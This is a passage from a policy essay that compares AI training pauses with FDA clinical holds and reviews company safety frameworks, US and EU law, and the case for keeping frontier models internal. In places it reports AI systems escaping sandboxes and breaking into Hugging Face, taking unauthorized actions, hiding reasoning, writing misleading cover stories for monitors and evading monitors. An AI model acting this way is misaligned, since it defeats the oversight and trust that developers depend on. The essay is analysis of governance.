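| FDA partial hold | Some of the trial work | Often months | The sponsor resolves every problem in the FDA's letter | FDA |
| OpenAI, RL pause | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
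| OpenAI, largest run | One RL run | Until 28 August | New security rules and good results from smaller runs | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, February | Three days of training discarded | Not stated | Changes to the faulty tasks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Repair and recertification of flagged environments | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier or a manual review | Anthropic |

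The short pauses don't by themselves show carelessness, because engineers can rebuild a sandbox in days, while a drug company on hold may need new animal studies that take months. Anthropic could also return its model to the state it was in three days earlier, which a doctor can't do for a patient who has already taken a drug.

The conditions for restarting training were sensible and in some ways like the FDA's, since each addressed the fault that had led to the halt. But neither company has said that anyone outside it had to agree before training resumed. A drug trial stays on hold until the FDA agrees in writing that it can resume, even if the sponsor is convinced that it has solved the problem. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government that it would delay Astra's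 release.

Many clinical holds never become public, and OpenAI and Anthropic published more about their reasons for pausing than many drug companies publish about the reasons for a hold. But FDA reviewers see the drug company's data even when the public doesn't.

### What outside reviewers have checked

Wijk and colleagues' investigation of OpenAI comes closest to an outside check, but it covered the break-in, not the pause. OpenAI also chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July, which left out the first escape attempts in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and had no duty to publish so much detail.

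By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its own incidents. METR does not appear to have published the findings yet. It has published three other reviews of Anthropic since then, none of them mainly about the training pauses.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, so they could assess its reasoning but not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

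That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would start to get much better access, similar to an employee's, and would publish its risk assessments. Two reviews followed on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

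An FDA reviewer who disagreed with a sponsor in this way could keep a trial on hold, but METR can only publish its opinion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

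### Does self-restraint work?

The case that it does rests mainly on Astra. OpenAI slowed work on a valuable product because of what the model might be able to do, before it was known to have harmed anyone and without a government order. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Toner argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a fixed delay. On that view, a two-week pause may be long enough if the repairs take two weeks.

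The companies also had reasons of their own to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. A company that needs scarce researchers may restrain itself even when no regulator can force it to.

But the companies sacrificed little in these pauses compared with what a serious danger might require. Both kept their products on sale and continued most kinds of research, and neither gave up a model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* summed up the two companies' measures with the words "neither is stopping". Pausing for a year while rivals continued would require much more self-restraint. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls,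 but it weakened that promise in February 2026.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework in August, the same month it used that framework to decide what Astra's rating required. There were good reasons to update a document that dated mostly from 2023, but a company that can change the conditions for restarting has less reason to fear failing them.

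Outsiders could not reliably tell who had paused. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. News coverage contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown a few days later. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some RL for several weeks, probably including 14 August. The two statements are compatible, because a company can stop its riskiest environments for repairs without thinking that it needs to stop training a model. Outsiders underestimated Anthropic's caution, and they could just as easily believe a company that overstates its own.

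Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step". Adler wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions", and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The record supports much of his assessment. The pauses show that companies will stop some work on weak evidence when they lose little by it and something has just alarmed them, but they are poor evidence that a company would stop for long or that outsiders would know if it resumed too soon.

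## Which company policies and laws cover models used only inside the company?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that covers at least some of the models they use only internally. California and the European Union also require the largest developers to manage some of the risks of internal use. But each company decides whether its own policy calls for a halt, and no official in California, New York or the European Union has clear power to stop a training run.

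### OpenAI's two levels of danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two levels for each ability. A High model makes known kinds of severe harm more likely, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, such as a novel pathogen comparable to the most dangerous existing ones.

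OpenAI must not release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it can continue developing the model under tighter security. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough at that level, it must "halt further development".

The framework also covers some internal use below the Critical level. If a model is High in hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". The framework doesn't give a number for "large-scale". Only a few employees used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but the July tests ran tens of thousands of agents, so OpenAI could have argued that the use was or wasn't large-scale.

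In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set different limits for releasing a model and for developing it further. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards, a model had to score medium or below to be released and high or below to be developed further. A model that was critical without safeguards could therefore stay in development if safeguards lowered its score to high. The limit on further development did not apply to "safety-enhancing development", and OpenAI described pausing as a last resort.

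The 2025 version dropped the second score, which came from running the ability tests again on a model with safeguards. OpenAI had come to think that repeating the tests was a mistake, and chose to assess each safeguard separately. That makes sense, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still comply once someone finds a jailbreak. But "sufficiently minimize" is a vaguer standard than a score. The newer text is stricter about Critical models, since it requires OpenAI to stop development until a standard exists, with no stated exception for safety work. It is weaker on outside checks. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent auditors would review its scores, but in 2025 it promised outside testing only when it thought a release warranted it and suitable testers were available.

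### The missing standard for Critical models

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. When it reported its training pause in August 2026, it promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Two weeks later, on 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, apparently without having updated the framework.

The revision does not appear to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. The company was still working on a framework to codify the idea. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described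 separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

The delay matters because the 2025 rule requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard. When Astra came under suspicion in August, OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new security rules. The framework allows this if the new rules count as the missing standard, but only OpenAI can decide whether they do.

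OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for its advice. The board can reverse that decision. FDA reviewers, by contrast, don't depend on the drug company for their jobs.

There is also some doubt about who runs the evaluations. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned them to a dedicated preparedness team, which was also to send monthly reports to the leadership and the board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

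### Anthropic's conditional promise

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with one that depends on its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

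Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if an ordinary year of better methods and more computing power has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double the pace would have the same effect as multiplying it by 81.

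In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model like this. It must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

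Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it paused some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026 without citing either condition as the reason.

Competition is a better argument against halting deployment than against halting development. As in the dispute over Fable, keeping a model off the market may prevent little misuse if criminals can switch to an equally dangerous one. But if one of Anthropic's models might break out of its sandbox during training, stopping that training prevents the break-out whatever anyone else does. Anthropic could reply that falling behind would reduce its influence over the industry. That matters, but a short pause on the riskiest work shouldn't reduce its influence much.

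Anthropic's policy addresses internal use more than many other policies do. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover Anthropic's public models and any internal model that could pose a significantly greater risk of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

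Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes a review that models go through before internal deployment. It also argues that, for several kinds of misaligned behaviour, internal use is more likely than external use to lead to a catastrophe. A model used inside an AI company can tamper with its successors' training and with the evidence about their safety, while a customer's copy usually cannot. If Anthropic is right, a ban on release would leave most of the danger from these behaviours in place.

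The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, approve each report and the resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors.

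Anthropic recommends much stricter rules for the industry than it promises to follow itself. It thinks that once AI can automate research, developers should have to show that their models would give little help in causing a catastrophe, even to insiders with full access, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

### Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

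Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, a model that reaches a misuse level can go on general release only after a governance body accepts a safety case for it. Google DeepMind also extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the AI research levels. The governance body is part of the company, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

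METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but they were not all the same companies.

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
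| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

Promises to halt development were almost as common as promises to halt deployment. But METR counted whether a policy had any such condition, and some conditions are much weaker than others. Meta's policy was to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. METR also counted the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced two months later. Anthropic would still belong in the first row under its new policy, but its promise now applies in fewer circumstances.

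OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to METR's quotation of the law. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

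The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of those risks, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so it can turn a voluntary promise to halt into a legal duty. But the company chooses which promises to put in that framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to comply with SB 53. Its promise to halt the development of Critical models is in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI keeps for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. California also forbids materially misleading statements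 about catastrophic risk. This ban might cover a broken promise made outside the compliance framework, but a violation would be harder to prove than a breach of the framework.

OpenAI applies the assessments in its legal framework to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models when the risk is that a model will evade oversight. California's wording is broader because it gives evading oversight as only one example of the internal risks a company must manage. Another example would be an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack.

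California's incident rules might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out that deception. The July agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied and how much the risk had grown.

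New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the ban applied only to deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

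### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three laws that lets an authority demand that a company take a model off the market. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer whose model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce that risk. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can ask the company to add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

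These fines are large enough to matter. A fine of 3 per cent would be 600 million dollars for a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, which is 600 times California's maximum of 1 million dollars for one violation. California's maximum is probably less than OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

The AI Act's coverage of unreleased models is much less clear. The Act requires developers to assess risks from development as well as use, but it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot might be essential to that product, while one that only designs experiments might not be.

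The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must define risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Of these rules, the Code comes closest to a development halt, but the company sets the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

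| Rules | In force | Duty for internal use | Power to take a model off the market | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; send summaries of assessments to the state | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | None | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Unclear before release | European Commission | None stated |
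| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Continue only if the company judges the risk acceptable | Through the Act | The company's own decision |

If a released model had a serious flaw, the Commission could perhaps influence training indirectly by demanding safeguards that required the company to train its next version differently. A state court might also order a company to follow its published framework if that framework clearly promised a halt. Both routes would be slow and open to legal challenge, whereas the FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone.

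### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it on 7 April 2026. During that time, before the rules for released models applied, Anthropic's staff had access to an unusually dangerous hacking tool that the public did not know existed.

California's three-monthly summaries could easily have missed this period. If a company sends one every 91 days, and a model's 42 days of internal use begin at a random point in that cycle, the chance that the model is public before the next summary is due is 49/91, or about 54 per cent. Even if a summary were due sooner, the company might not have finished an assessment to summarise.

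Anthropic's own policy is somewhat quicker. Besides its regular reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than any it has already analysed. A slow determination therefore delays the report. If today's rule had applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic had made the determination on the first day, the analysis would have been due about 12 days before the announcement. If Anthropic had taken two weeks to decide, the deadline would have fallen after the announcement. The rule covers only those two risks, so hacking ability alone does not trigger it.

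In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Officials could then learn that a powerful model is coming, but not how the company's staff and agents are using it. It is also doubtful whether the duty applies to a model the company never intends to sell.

None of these rules would have let an outsider delay the internal use. The FDA's 30-day review before a first drug trial would have taken up most of the six weeks.

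Mythos Preview did at least reach outside partners, which triggered other duties. A company that holds its models back for longer also postpones those duties. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei wrote in the essay announcing the pause that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Current laws mostly leave that decision to the developers.

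### Closing the gap

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 study of American and European rules, identifies three weaknesses. The rules are ambiguous about whether they cover internal systems. They assess a model at fixed points, although a company may keep changing it. Regulators also depend on the company for information about models that no customer can test. All three weaknesses would have affected the oversight of Mythos Preview.

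In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment. Companies would also set rules for which people and AI systems may use a model, and for what, and an internal board would oversee this. Each company would share key information with selected parts of government and plan with them for emergencies. These measures would make a dangerous project easier to notice, but without the power to halt it, the government could still only ask the company to stop.

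One objection to wider rules is that companies would have to write too many reports. A company may produce many versions of a model in a week of training, and a full safety report on each would take longer than that. Regulators could instead review a family of similar models together and require a new review only when a model gains significantly greater abilities or much wider access. Anthropic already uses a similar rule for its risk reports and suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models. Keeping California's revenue threshold would mostly spare small developers the burden, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

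Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed report on an unreleased model could show competitors how to build it or show attackers which safeguards are weak. California keeps the summaries it receives out of public records, which protects the company but prevents outsiders from judging whether the state has responded well. The officials who read such reports would need enough expertise to spot what is missing, and enough security that the secrets were not easier to steal from them than from the company.

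Wider rules could also slow down safety research, which often requires access to the most capable models. Researchers can't test a monitor on a dangerous model if nobody is allowed to run it. OpenAI's 2023 exception for safety-enhancing development was meant to avoid this problem. But the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was itself safety work, so an exception based on the purpose of the work would have let it continue. A better exception would allow any research, for safety or otherwise, that strictly limited what the model could reach. OpenAI restarted its paused work on roughly that basis in August.

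## What happens if the strongest models stay inside the companies?

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Faisal's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (2026) describes a third option, which was to sell narrower products with limited outside access.

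An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company announced a permanent end to public releases, but six days later Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

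Anthropic's reply fits the employees' worries. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a company can't tell what a model is doing, its staff are in danger as well as its customers. The sources were anonymous and Axios published no test results, but OpenAI had already found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

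### An unreleased model can work

A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it can't sell, and its chemists can't use that drug to invent the next one, but an AI company can use an unreleased model internally as soon as it is trained. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

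So far, AI mostly helps people do AI research. If AI took over enough of that work, a model could design and train its own successor without human help, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

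In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Results varied widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

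An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reported that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded, a person had stepped in at least once.

All these figures measure activity, and progress may be much slower. Suppose agents do a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If *f* is 26 per cent, research goes only about 1.35 times as fast, because people still need 74 per cent of the original time. A shortage of computing power could reduce the gain further.

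METR tried to measure the progress itself, using about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A summary by Globaia adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and that it guessed AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On those central estimates, Anthropic would be working at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people lead.

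Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug new models, which is much less than a model building its successor alone. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the lab's situation changed quickly or its October measurements missed some of AI's help.

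The evidence for a large speed-up is therefore strongest at Anthropic, and even there it is uncertain. But a ban on release would not remove whatever speed-up exists. If researchers lost access to only the newest model, they would still keep part of the speed-up, because older models can do some of the same work.

### Discoveries that leave the company

An unreleased model can affect people outside the company that built it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

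The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both still moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

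A deployment halt could not have prevented any of this, because a company that keeps a model from the public can still discover something dangerous with it and then has to decide whom to tell. Keeping the discovery secret may not work for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third with a similar model might find them too, and might tell nobody. That is a good reason to warn defenders early, and perhaps to let careful companies look for such weaknesses.

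Other discoveries are harmless or valuable. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. The public can therefore still benefit from a model that stays internal, but the company chooses which problems the model works on.

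### The case for keeping models internal

Keeping a model inside the company would prevent customers from misusing it. That is a large benefit, because filters can fail. The UK's AI Security Institute took only hours to find a way around some of Fable's filters. A company can check who its employees are before giving them access, and it can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers.

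Keeping a model internal does less good if the company uses it more heavily because it can't sell it. The hypothetical model from earlier would, if dangerous, do $60 million of damage through customers, $25 million through its own actions inside the company and $15 million through theft. Keeping it internal removes the $60 million. If the company then uses it *k* times as much as before, and the damage from the model's own actions grows in proportion, the total is (25*k* + 15) million dollars. This is less than the $100 million of damage from releasing the model only if *k* is below 3.4.

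A delay also gives engineers time to fix faults before anyone depends on the model. Retraining a model with no customers is much easier than taking one away from hospitals and software firms overnight, as happened with Fable in June. But time only helps with faults the company can find. By the rule of three, if 5,000 employees use a model and none encounters a particular failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 600 in every million customers. Customers will also try things that engineers at an AI company never would.

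Another argument is that lost sales would slow development of the next model. AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing power, and that revenue has been growing quickly. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. A company that could sell only last year's model would probably grow more slowly and have less to spend on training.

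That effect could be slow to appear, because the company still has the chips that would have served the new model to customers. It could use them for reinforcement learning, which largely consists of running a model on tasks. Something similar happened inside OpenAI after it restricted work on Astra on 7 August. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent for Astra-class models and rose by 17 per cent for other models. OpenAI notes that the rise made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

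Internal-only use could therefore speed up research at first and slow it down later. Companies would also keep worrying about their competitors. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" rivals. A ban on sales might reduce commercial pressure, but a company that feared a rival's unreleased model would still want a better one.

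### The case against

Outsiders can't test a model they don't have access to. Amazon's researchers reported Fable's jailbreak within two days of the model's release, and other experts could soon compare Fable's behavior with that of rival models. If Fable had stayed internal, only people Anthropic invited could have looked for such problems.

Invited reviewers can still be very useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. The reviewers found this weakness without being able to buy access to every internal model.

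In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could see training records that no customer sees, so they might provide better scrutiny than a public release does. But Anthropic can still withhold evidence from publication, as it did with METR's October assessment.

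Outsiders also have little evidence of how well a company could contain a model, and good containment matters more when models stay internal. Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published containment plans, according to the design firm ZURB. OpenAI came first with only 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused some work and described what it did. Legal caution may explain some of the companies' silence, since a company that breaks a specific promise could face a claim for deceptive marketing.

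Internal-only use would also concentrate power. A few executives would decide whether to use the best available model for medicines, weapons or their own company's profits, and whom to tell first about its discoveries. In the cryptography case, the US government heard first and briefed Britain. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and these executives would face less outside pressure if nobody else could use the model.

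General release spreads that power unevenly. The company still holds the weights, can run the model without filters, and can afford to run many more copies than most customers. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up $23,000 a day in agent costs, or more than $8 million a year at that rate. Release also gives some power to criminals. A company that kept a model internal could reduce the danger from its own leaders by logging every use and requiring several people, including someone from outside, to approve the most dangerous tasks. Without such controls, internal-only use would require a great deal of trust in very few people.

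A long delay would also widen the gap between what the companies can do and what the public has seen, and METR's estimates give a rough idea of how fast. If a company releases nothing new for a year but improves its models twice as fast as before, the gap grows by what used to be two years of progress.

| Time without a new release | Added gap at 1.3 times the old pace | At twice the old pace | At three times the old pace |
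|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 16 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 24 months | 31 months | 48 months | 72 months |

These figures assume that the pace stays constant and that no other company releases a comparable model. Legislators and security teams would prepare for the models they knew about. If the company then released its best model to everyone at once, both groups would have to deal with several years of progress in a day, and any fault that appeared only in wide use would affect all users at the same time.

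The company could avoid much of this by publishing test results while it held the model back, then releasing it in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. According to TheBlaze, a conservative news outlet, the company considered the model too risky for general release because people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. OpenAI published smaller versions first and the full one about nine months after the announcement. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, so this is poor evidence that staged release would work for a model that can break into networks. The case better illustrates how a company's first judgement of danger can be too cautious.

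### Release to vetted partners

Companies already compromise between general release and internal-only use by giving selected outsiders access to a model. According to TheBlaze, one restricted release of Claude went to Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, among others. Organisations like these can repair software that millions of people use, so a small business may benefit without having access to the model.

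A company can also release a model to everyone and restrict only its most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did at first with Astra. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted researchers models with fewer guardrails, ZURB reports. Mills describes how companies could instead keep their best models to themselves and sell products for science, mathematics or business that give customers some of the benefit.

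Limited release resembles drug trials, which expand from a few dozen volunteers to several thousand patients, with doctors reporting side effects at each step. It brings in some revenue, gives outsiders a chance to find faults, and narrows the gap between the abilities of private and public models. Because partners use a hosted model, the company can cut off their access within hours. But a careless partner can endanger people who never agreed to the test, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial mainly risks their own health.

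That danger grows with the number of partners. Anthropic's list for Mythos grew from 111 organisations to about 161. Suppose each partner has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker use the model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* partners does so in a year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 67 per cent for 111 partners and 80 per cent for 161. The 1 per cent is invented, and close monitoring could lower the real figure. But a leak still becomes likely before the list grows very long, and general release makes some misuse practically certain.

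Someone also has to choose the partners. A company would tend to favour large customers and familiar names, and the June dispute over a South Korean telecommunications firm showed that a government can object after the choice is made. Small hospitals and foreign defenders may need the model as much as a large bank does. It would help to have a way to appeal and published criteria, like the FDA's rules on who may receive an experimental drug outside a trial. A sensible policy would start with partners who repair widely used software, require them to report problems, and add others only after the first group had used the model without serious trouble.

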